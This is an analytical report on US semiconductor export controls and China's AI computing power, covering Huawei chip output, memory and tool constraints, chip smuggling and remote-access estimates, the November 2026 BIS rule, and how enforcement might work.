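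Lower profits are not conclusive either. A Chinese copy of an American etching machine is a waste of money by commercial standards, but Beijing wants one if it can no longer buy the original. The better test of self-sufficiency is whether Chinese factories can make more and better chips.

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia says that American export policy has "already largely backfired". The best argument for this view is that the controls gave Chinese phone makers and AI developers a reason to help local chip suppliers fix their faults. Beijing had been funding a chip industry for years, but these companies had little reason to help while they could buy better chips from abroad.

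The usual reply is right that Beijing was seeking self-sufficiency long before October 2022. In 2014 China published a national plan for its chip industry and set up the Big Fund. Its Made in China 2025 programme, launched in 2015, aimed to meet 70 percent of the country's chip needs at home within ten years, a target it missed badly.

A second reply is that money and motive don't help much if a company can't buy the machines and memory it needs. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), centers on the argument that Huawei is falling further behind because of controls it hasn't been able to overcome. The 60 percent price rise for the 950DT supports this argument. When a company already sells everything it can make, extra demand raises its margin more than its output. The larger margin can still pay for research, so the controls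 may help Huawei later even if they do little for its production now.

Whether the controls build up China's chip industry depends on how much China would have invested in chips, and how many it would have made, without them. The Big Fund gives a very rough idea of the investment. Its second round was 47 percent larger than its first. At the same growth rate, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the actual 344 billion is only 15 percent above trend. But two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the second may itself have been a response to US restrictions, since it came after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019. Private and local investment could also have responded to the controls much more strongly than the fund did.

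The controls' effect on output is harder to judge, because China could have made more advanced chips without becoming more self-sufficient. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government never let ASML deliver it. With such machines, SMIC would probably be making more advanced chips today, but with foreign tools. The controls have plausibly made Chinese chip production more self-sufficient and less advanced than it would otherwise be. People who say the controls backfired tend to point to the greater self-sufficiency, while those who disagree tend to point to the less advanced chips.

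Controls on finished chips should therefore be judged separately from controls on tools. The chip thresholds give Chinese designers customers, while the limits on tools and memory restrict what those designers can supply. Selling China more Nvidia chips would weaken the incentive to buy from Huawei only if Beijing allowed the purchases. In 2025 McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But Beijing also restricted purchases of the much faster H200 after Washington began to license it, which suggests that China now wants to protect its chipmakers whatever the United States offers. Beijing might not have felt able to restrict those purchases if the controls had not given its chipmakers their start.

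### Production at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together they have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have that of 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The estimate starts from the memory Huawei could obtain:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
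|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

**Memory.** Epoch AI considers the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit on Huawei's production. Huawei designed its 950PR chip around the shortage. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT and is meant for reading a user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data. Huawei puts the scarce HBM into the 950DT, which generates the answer.

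How much HBM China can make is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, and the smaller XMC can supply those 240,000 chips. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as it got domestically, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

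**Chipmaking tools.** SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints its finest patterns with older deep-ultraviolet machines, exposing the same layer several times. This is slow and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. The next version should fit only about 20 percent more. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

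SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips that work, but Huawei's designs suggest that it is low. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei cut them to about 400. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. Suppose, for illustration, that D is 0.2. Then 26 percent of the larger dies are free of defects, and 45 percent of the smaller ones. Huawei can also sell imperfect parts. Shan and Patel found that it sorts both processors and memory into grades and pairs the weaker ones, whereas Nvidia sorts only its processors.

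Poor yields probably don't limit the number of Ascend chips, though. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026. A wafer holds about 140 of the smaller dies, so at a 45 percent yield, all the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 34,000 wafers, less than one month's capacity. Even at a 10 percent yield, they would need less than three months' capacity. These lines also make chips for Huawei's phones, and Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) gives an idea of how many phones it has sold since 2023, but phone chips are small. So the tool controls seem mainly to limit how good each Ascend chip is, while the memory controls seem mainly to limit how many Huawei can finish.

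Much less is known about Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers than about Huawei. In late 2025, JP Morgan expected Cambricon to get 25,000 to 30,000 large dies from SMIC that year and 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Even the 2026 forecast is well below Huawei's output, and Cambricon has to buy memory in the same tight market.

**DeepSeek's traffic.** The best evidence that developers can use the new chips came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. The company says these chips already handle a substantial part of the model's live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), half of users waited at most 277 milliseconds for an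 answer to begin, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

Those are good speeds for a commercial service, but caching helped a great deal. The system had already processed and stored 97 percent of the input, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), so it had to compute only a small part of each prompt. Revenue was about 118 yuan, or $17, per chip per hour, according to the same report. At that rate, a $20,000 chip in constant heavy use would earn back its price in about seven weeks, not counting the cost of servers, power and staff. This may explain why customers accept Huawei's price rises. DeepSeek's figures are for running a finished model, though, and training a leading model on Ascend chips is harder.

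### How the forecasts have done

McGuire's CFR analysis forecast that Huawei would make about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures come from a scenario McGuire considered very aggressive. In the median case, Huawei's output was under 3 percent of Nvidia's, falling to 1 percent by 2027.

| Forecast of chips made | 2025 | 2026 |
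|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI's later estimate, for Huawei | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made four times as many chips in 2025 as the Commerce Department had expected all of China to make, which matches McGuire's aggressive case. Its estimate for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two cases. The forecast of Huawei's share has been more accurate, at just under 4 percent, because Nvidia's output also grew quickly. Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain, and its range for Huawei's share in 2026 goes up to 6 percent.

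The forecasters may still have been right about Chinese factories, because much of Huawei's output in 2025 used foreign parts that it got through gaps in the controls or stockpiled before they tightened. TSMC had made nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls, enough for almost 1.5 million of the two-die 910C. An examination of a 910C found TSMC processors alongside memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's output is therefore a poor measure of how far China had replaced foreign suppliers.

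In September 2026, Huawei moved up the release of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). Huawei says the 960 will be about twice as fast as the 950, which would put it level with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. McGuire had expected Nvidia's best chip to be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, assuming the 960 would not arrive until the end of that year. The earlier release should narrow that gap if Huawei can make the chip in quantity, but the company admitted at the same event that it can't meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

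McGuire's 2 percent estimate for 2027 assumes that Huawei will make 4 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign parts in 2026, so making that many would require far more Chinese HBM than anyone has yet seen, or much more smuggling.

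## How do restricted chips still reach Chinese developers, and can this be stopped?

Chinese developers get access to restricted American chips in two ways. The first is diversion, in which a company outside China buys servers and middlemen send them on to the mainland, in breach of US law. The second is remote access, in which a Chinese company rents servers in a data centre abroad. This was generally lawful until November 2026. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the two together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power.

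### Renting chips abroad

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its export regulations, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Singapore could therefore buy Nvidia servers, install them in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba, as long as neither the Singaporean company nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

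Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the US government mostly chose this rental system, and for good reasons. One advantage is that a provider can cut off a customer's access to rented chips, whereas nobody can recall a chip after selling it. But this only helps if the provider is independent of the customer. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba, reportedly borrowed money from Alibaba and put up its Malaysian business as collateral.

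The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, remote access gives China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than the computing power of all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. The 2027 figure is a forecast from October, before BIS changed the rules.

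### Counting smuggled chips

Diversion is harder to measure because the people involved hide it, and a count based only on documents is very small. In *Covert Compute*, a report from the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched trade data and Chinese government records and found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. Kondi also found that Chinese universities and institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million over about six months. Kondi writes that these findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they include only chips named in documents.

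*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tries to estimate what the documents miss. The researchers started from press reports of individual deals and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for the unknowns, such as how many front companies exist and how much each one buys. The median result was about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, but anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was plausible. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

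Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same quantity from two opposite starting points. It counts chips in H100 equivalents, rating each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100.

Epoch AI added up the chips described in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90 percent of that total. Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100 equivalents.

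On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers. This gave a median of 700,000. Combining the two sides' estimates gave 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

| H100 equivalents smuggled | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
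|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

These estimates partly depend on one another. The newsletter ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI also took much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS. The export-side estimates all depend on the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators detect, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's central value is about 25 percent, a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 100,000 detected chips reached China, the true total would be 400,000 at that rate, 1 million at a rate of 10 percent, and 125,000 at 80 percent.

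The highest of these public figures comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, not counting the H20 and similar models. That would run about 1.15 million H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the computing power could be considerably greater. The figure doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's estimate, which stops almost a year earlier and has a range that goes up to 1.6 million.

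SemiAnalysis gets its figure from the Accelerator Model, a commercial database that tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. Nanos and colleagues explain that far more chips leave the factories than the firm can find in data centres outside China. But that difference includes any errors in either count. Chips waiting in a warehouse, or running in a data centre that SemiAnalysis has missed, would also look like chips in China.

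### What customs records show

Nanos and colleagues also argue that public trade statistics suggest a lot of Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The two governments record rerouted servers differently. If a Taiwanese factory ships a server to Malaysia and a trader then sends it to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import of Taiwanese origin.

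The same customs category covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues use prices to judge whether the shipments contain restricted chips. Dividing value by quantity gives $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for the shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia, after a steep rise in 2026. Eight Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each would cost $320,000 before the rest of the server, so these look like AI servers. The firm's estimate of at least $11 billion of trade in 2026 comes from these records.

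A high average price is good evidence that most of the money went on expensive machines, but weaker evidence of how many AI machines were shipped. Suppose nine ordinary servers cost $20,000 each and one large AI rack costs $4 million. The rack accounts for 96 percent of the value, and it raises the average to $418,000, which would suggest that all ten were AI servers. Nanos and colleagues go too far when they infer from the higher average that more AI chips go from Malaysia to China than to the United States. A higher average can show that AI machines are a larger share of a shipment, but not that there are more of them.

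A high price also doesn't mean that a chip is illegal, since China can buy H200s under licence. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of those have arrived since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025. Even at $40,000 each, they would account for only $1.6 billion of the $11 billion. Some of the rest could be other expensive equipment.

SemiAnalysis sells the databases it cites, so it has a commercial interest in there being a large hidden trade that only close tracking can reveal. But customs records are public, and a narrower check of them also suggests hidden trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce this pattern, because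 restricted chips are legal to sell inside China, so importers have little reason to hide them, while exporters have a strong reason not to declare them. The $3.2 billion gap is not proof either, since goods that only pass through a port can also go unrecorded.

### Prosecutions and Megaspeed

In the largest criminal case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that a front company bought $2.5 billion worth and that brokers diverted most of them, though in the indictment they trace only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025. The front company was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. Before shipping, a supplier could have compared the servers' power needs with Thailand's data-centre capacity. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, and the country has only a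 few hundred in total.

In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Few of these cases have reached a verdict. One of the firmer figures, from a plea deal in the Hao Global case, covers just 1,776 chips. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

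Megaspeed may have used both channels. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 of the chips but couldn't locate the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

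Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses. Jensen Huang has said the company "counted every one", but Nvidia hasn't published a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, about 40 percent of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations were never missing. Epoch AI's model already allows for that possibility, but its central estimate would presumably fall.

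A further allegation would raise the estimate. The Information, citing two people who know a senior Megaspeed executive, reported that the executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, bringing about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, presents the figure as a sign that other intermediaries were involved.

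The affair also raised doubts about the regulator. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed an Entity List designation for months. The Justice Department took over the investigation. In November 2026 Huang resigned over a relationship with the Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board later reinstated him. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November.

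For years Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. After recent reports of B300s in state-owned China Telecom's network, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair from Nvidia's point of view, since Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents are about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. But they are also a third of China's, which the controls are supposed to limit.

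### The November 2026 rule

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the new rule, which BIS issued as "interim final". Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this label lets an agency skip much of the normal process, so the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

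The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before shipping or transferring advanced chips anywhere abroad if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly likely. The rule regulates the chips and does not treat computing time as an export, so the bureau's earlier opinions still apply, but much more narrowly.

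The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

or roughly 760 H100s, which fill 95 eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of about 55,900, some 215 chips are enough. This leaves room for an ordinary business but not for a leading AI lab, which trains on many thousands of chips at once.

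Because a lab could try to rent a little from each of many sites, the rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. Renting the equivalent of 1 million H100s while staying under the threshold would take more than 1,300 unlinked sites. Splitting work this way is especially impractical for training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

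The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Operators that already supplied more than the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That threat is strongest against operators that want to expand. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose, unless BIS puts it on the Entity List.

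BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show users, on the grounds that they don't pose the same security threat. This exemption may be the hardest part to police, because large Chinese internet companies run recommender systems and also develop AI models, and the same Nvidia chip can be used for both. BIS would need to know what a tenant is running as well as who it is.

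To limit diversion, a separate rule now requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. This exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones, but the rule on Chinese tenants still applies to their data centres in these countries.

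BIS reviews applications for data centres with Chinese tenants case by case, so it could still allow a lot of renting. One policy Rhodium Group considers would direct Chinese demand to the big American cloud companies. The US government could then see who was using the chips and cut off their access, but Chinese developers would keep much of the computing power they could lose under the November rule.

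The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to order advanced chips from foreign factories. This change responds to the kind of gap that let Huawei obtain dies from TSMC. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS is a small agency for the job of stopping chip smuggling. Its annual budget was $191 million in mid-2025, only part of which pays for enforcement. The White House asked Congress for $313 million at that time. CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases had probably made about $140 million in profit, compared with an annual enforcement budget of $55 million. In the first years of the controls, a single BIS officer reportedly covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

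Smuggling is profitable enough to continue despite occasional seizures. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price. A smuggler who sells at 1.5 times cost breaks even if officials seize a third of the shipments, or half if the price is twice the cost. Fines and prison lower these break-even rates, but only for people the authorities can reach. Investigators also tend to uncover schemes after the chips have gone, so a conviction may deter other smugglers but won't recover the chips.

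CNAS argues that more enforcement would pay for itself, because several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, more than BIS's entire budget. It also recommends rewarding whistleblowers and requiring companies to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands. Help from other governments matters too. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

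The most ambitious proposal is to have chips report their location. According to Chatham House, the Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. CNAS thinks software could do this, and that BIS could require it through export licences without waiting for Congress.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. Someone trying to cheat can't make the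 chip seem closer than it is, because they can delay the reply but not speed it up.

A location check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, and a smuggler can avoid it by keeping the chip offline. But if a large customer's chips stop replying, BIS knows which ones to look for and who bought them. Chips already sold may lack the necessary software. Location checks also don't prevent remote access, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

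Customers may object to the cost and to an American company or agency knowing where their equipment is. A timed reply gives a rough distance and exposes none of the customer's data, so the loss of privacy seems modest. A remote off switch would be much more intrusive and would give hackers a target, which is a good reason to keep it out of any such law. Lost sales are the more serious worry. Buyers who distrust tracked chips could switch suppliers, as satellite buyers did in the 2000s, and a Chinese supplier might one day advertise its chips as untracked.

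The main bill on remote access is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq notes that a Senate version has sponsors from both parties. The Senate still has to pass the bill, and the President has to sign it.

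The bill matters even after the November rule, because that rule applies only when someone exports or transfers a chip. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, without the chips leaving the country. Giving BIS power over the cloud service itself would close that gap. It would also require cloud companies to check who their customers are, and the American Action Forum warns that such legislation would probably limit AI development in the United States too.

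Remote access should be easier to stop than diversion. A data centre large enough to matter is hard to hide and needs a big power supply, and its operator usually wants more chips later, whereas diverting a server takes only one dishonest buyer. Both channels serve the same customers, so if the new rule works, Chinese developers who lose their rented chips will offer more for smuggled ones, and BIS will need more inspectors just to stop diversion from growing.

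## How much computing power do the controls keep from China?

Chinese developers could probably use about 4.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, including chips they rent abroad. That is roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The true figure could easily be a million lower or two million higher, mainly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. Estimating what China would have had without the controls is even harder, and during 2026 the Chinese government itself kept out chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell.

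### Adding up China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the fullest public account, estimates that China had acquired chips equivalent to 2.8 million H100s by about the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated the computing power needed to train and run China's models and got nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

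A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of the article, provides a rough official check. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals only about half as many.

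To bring the account up to the end of 2026, each item needs another year of chips.

Legal imports are the best documented. China had bought about 460,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, nearly half of them as H20s. In 2026 it added between 40,000 and 130,000 H200s, each counted as one H100. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a slower Nvidia product that complies with US rules, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nobody has published a count of deliveries, but if the card is about as fast as the H20 and the whole order arrives, it would add some 450,000 H100 equivalents and roughly double the legal total.

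Much of the computing power usually called domestic came from a foreign foundry, TSMC. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which have one processor die each, and 650,000 of the two-die 910C, for a total of 1.9 million dies. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 adds 430,000 910Cs, bringing the total to about 2.8 million dies. TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in breach of the controls, so it could have supplied almost all of these chips, though SMIC probably made the dies for some. McGuire also raises this possibility. Together, the chips have about as much computing power as 1 million H100s.

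The other Chinese chips come to nearly as much. Huawei's newer 950s account for about 550,000 H100 equivalents, based on Epoch AI's production estimate. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon and the smaller designers had sold about 200,000 by the end of 2025, and the total below assumes they sold the same amount again in 2026.

Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips was 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Another year at the 2025 rate would bring the total to 1.1 million, about what SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts implies. ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented chips, about 1 million, matches the later estimate for 2026 reported by ServerNews. Cloud companies could settle how much computing power China rents, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that they don't publish the figure, if they track it, and that as far as its author knows, they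 don't give it to the US government either.

| Source of computing power, end of 2026 | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.5 million | 0.4–1.2 million |
| Ascend 910B and 910C, largely with TSMC processors | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.3 million |
| Other Chinese chips | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.7 million |
| Smuggled chips | 1.1 million | 0.5–2.8 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
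| Total | 4.6 million | 3.7–6.7 million |

The ranges are rough because they extend the published ones in proportion. The range for the total assumes the errors in the five estimates are independent. The total would be as low as 2.7 million, or as high as 8.8 million, only if all five were wrong in the same direction.

Uncertainty about smuggling affects the total most. Going from the low to the high estimate of smuggled chips adds 2.3 million H100 equivalents, half the central total, while doing the same for rented chips adds 1.2 million. ChinaTalk calls rented capacity "the mother of all uncertainties", but the two ranges were about equally wide in its account, and smuggled chips have had another year to accumulate since then. Rented capacity could change faster, because operators with large Chinese tenants need a licence by February 2027.

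China's share of the world's computing power fell in 2026 because its total grew by about half while the world's more than doubled. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of China's total, 2.8 million H100 equivalents, was about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold. Nvidia alone made about 23 million more in 2026.

### Why estimates of the gap disagree

Published estimates of the American lead in computing power range from about 2:1 to 25:1. Most could be right, because they measure different things.

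The smallest ratio of US to Chinese capacity comes from electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity for the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, or 2.3 to 1. It reports that earlier estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. Power capacity indicates how many chips a country could run, but it includes data centres that do no AI work, and Chinese chips do less computing per watt.

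Counting chips gives a slightly larger lead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones for the end of 2025, about 3 to 1. This understates the lead because it counts an H20 as equal to an H100. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the 4.6 million Chinese chips are equivalent to only about 1.9 million H100s. CSIS also leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which overstates the lead and partly offsets the understatement.

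The rest of the world has about 6 H100 equivalents for each one available to China, based on ChinaTalk's figures, which adjust for chip speed and include smuggled and rented chips. The American lead is somewhat smaller than that, since some of the rest of the world's chips serve Europe, the Gulf and other places.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This is the largest ratio, and it compares only the two companies' new chips. It is a good guide to how China would fare if it had to rely on Huawei alone, but not to how much computing power its developers have now, most of which came from other sources or earlier years.

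Another way to measure the gap is to compare single sites. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) bases its estimate on satellite images and Huawei's own documents. Cooling equipment visible from above indicates how much power a building can use, and multiplying that power by the efficiency of the chips inside gives the computing capacity. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, which would put Colossus 2 at about 1.2 million. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

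A single site matters because developers usually train a leading model on chips that are close together. CSIS argues that the right measure is whether China can gather enough chips for one of its labs to match the American ones, rather than national totals. On that view, 7 percent is a bad result for China. But Horinger holds less than 2 percent of the computing power in the account above, so its size reflects how thinly China spreads its chips as much as how many it has. Chinese companies may also have larger clusters abroad. ChinaTalk's biggest single unknown is a site in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

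All these figures use the chips' theoretical speed. On ChinaTalk's measure, a 910C is worth 77 percent of an H100, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers got about 60 percent in practice. If the same proportional shortfall applies to all Chinese chips, the table's 2 million H100 equivalents of Chinese design fall to about 1.6 million. Theoretical speed undervalues China's H20s, however, because they run trained models much better than their arithmetic speed suggests.

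ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection seems mistaken if the chips are all in one place, because it hardly matters how far away the engineers are.

### What China would have bought

None of these ratios measures how much computing power the controls keep from China, because they also reflect how much each side spends. McGuire cites figures showing that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, though he thinks the Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't get chips.

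One estimate starts from China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, which was 20 to 25 percent. If China bought the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would get 4.6 to 5.8 million H100 equivalents, more than all the computing power it has now. The estimate is surely too high, because American demand has grown so much since then and, with chips scarce, the extra Chinese orders would have pushed up prices.

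The order for RTX Pro cards gives a second estimate based on money that Chinese companies were apparently ready to spend. Its list price is over $35 billion. At $40,000 each, that would buy 875,000 of Nvidia's B300s, with about 3.1 million H100 equivalents of total processing performance (TPP). The cards themselves provide about 450,000 if they match the H20. So three companies appear willing to pay full price for perhaps a seventh of the arithmetic, which is strong evidence that they were short of permitted chips and not of money. (The comparison flatters the B300 a little, because TPP gives credit for its very high speed on 4-bit numbers.)

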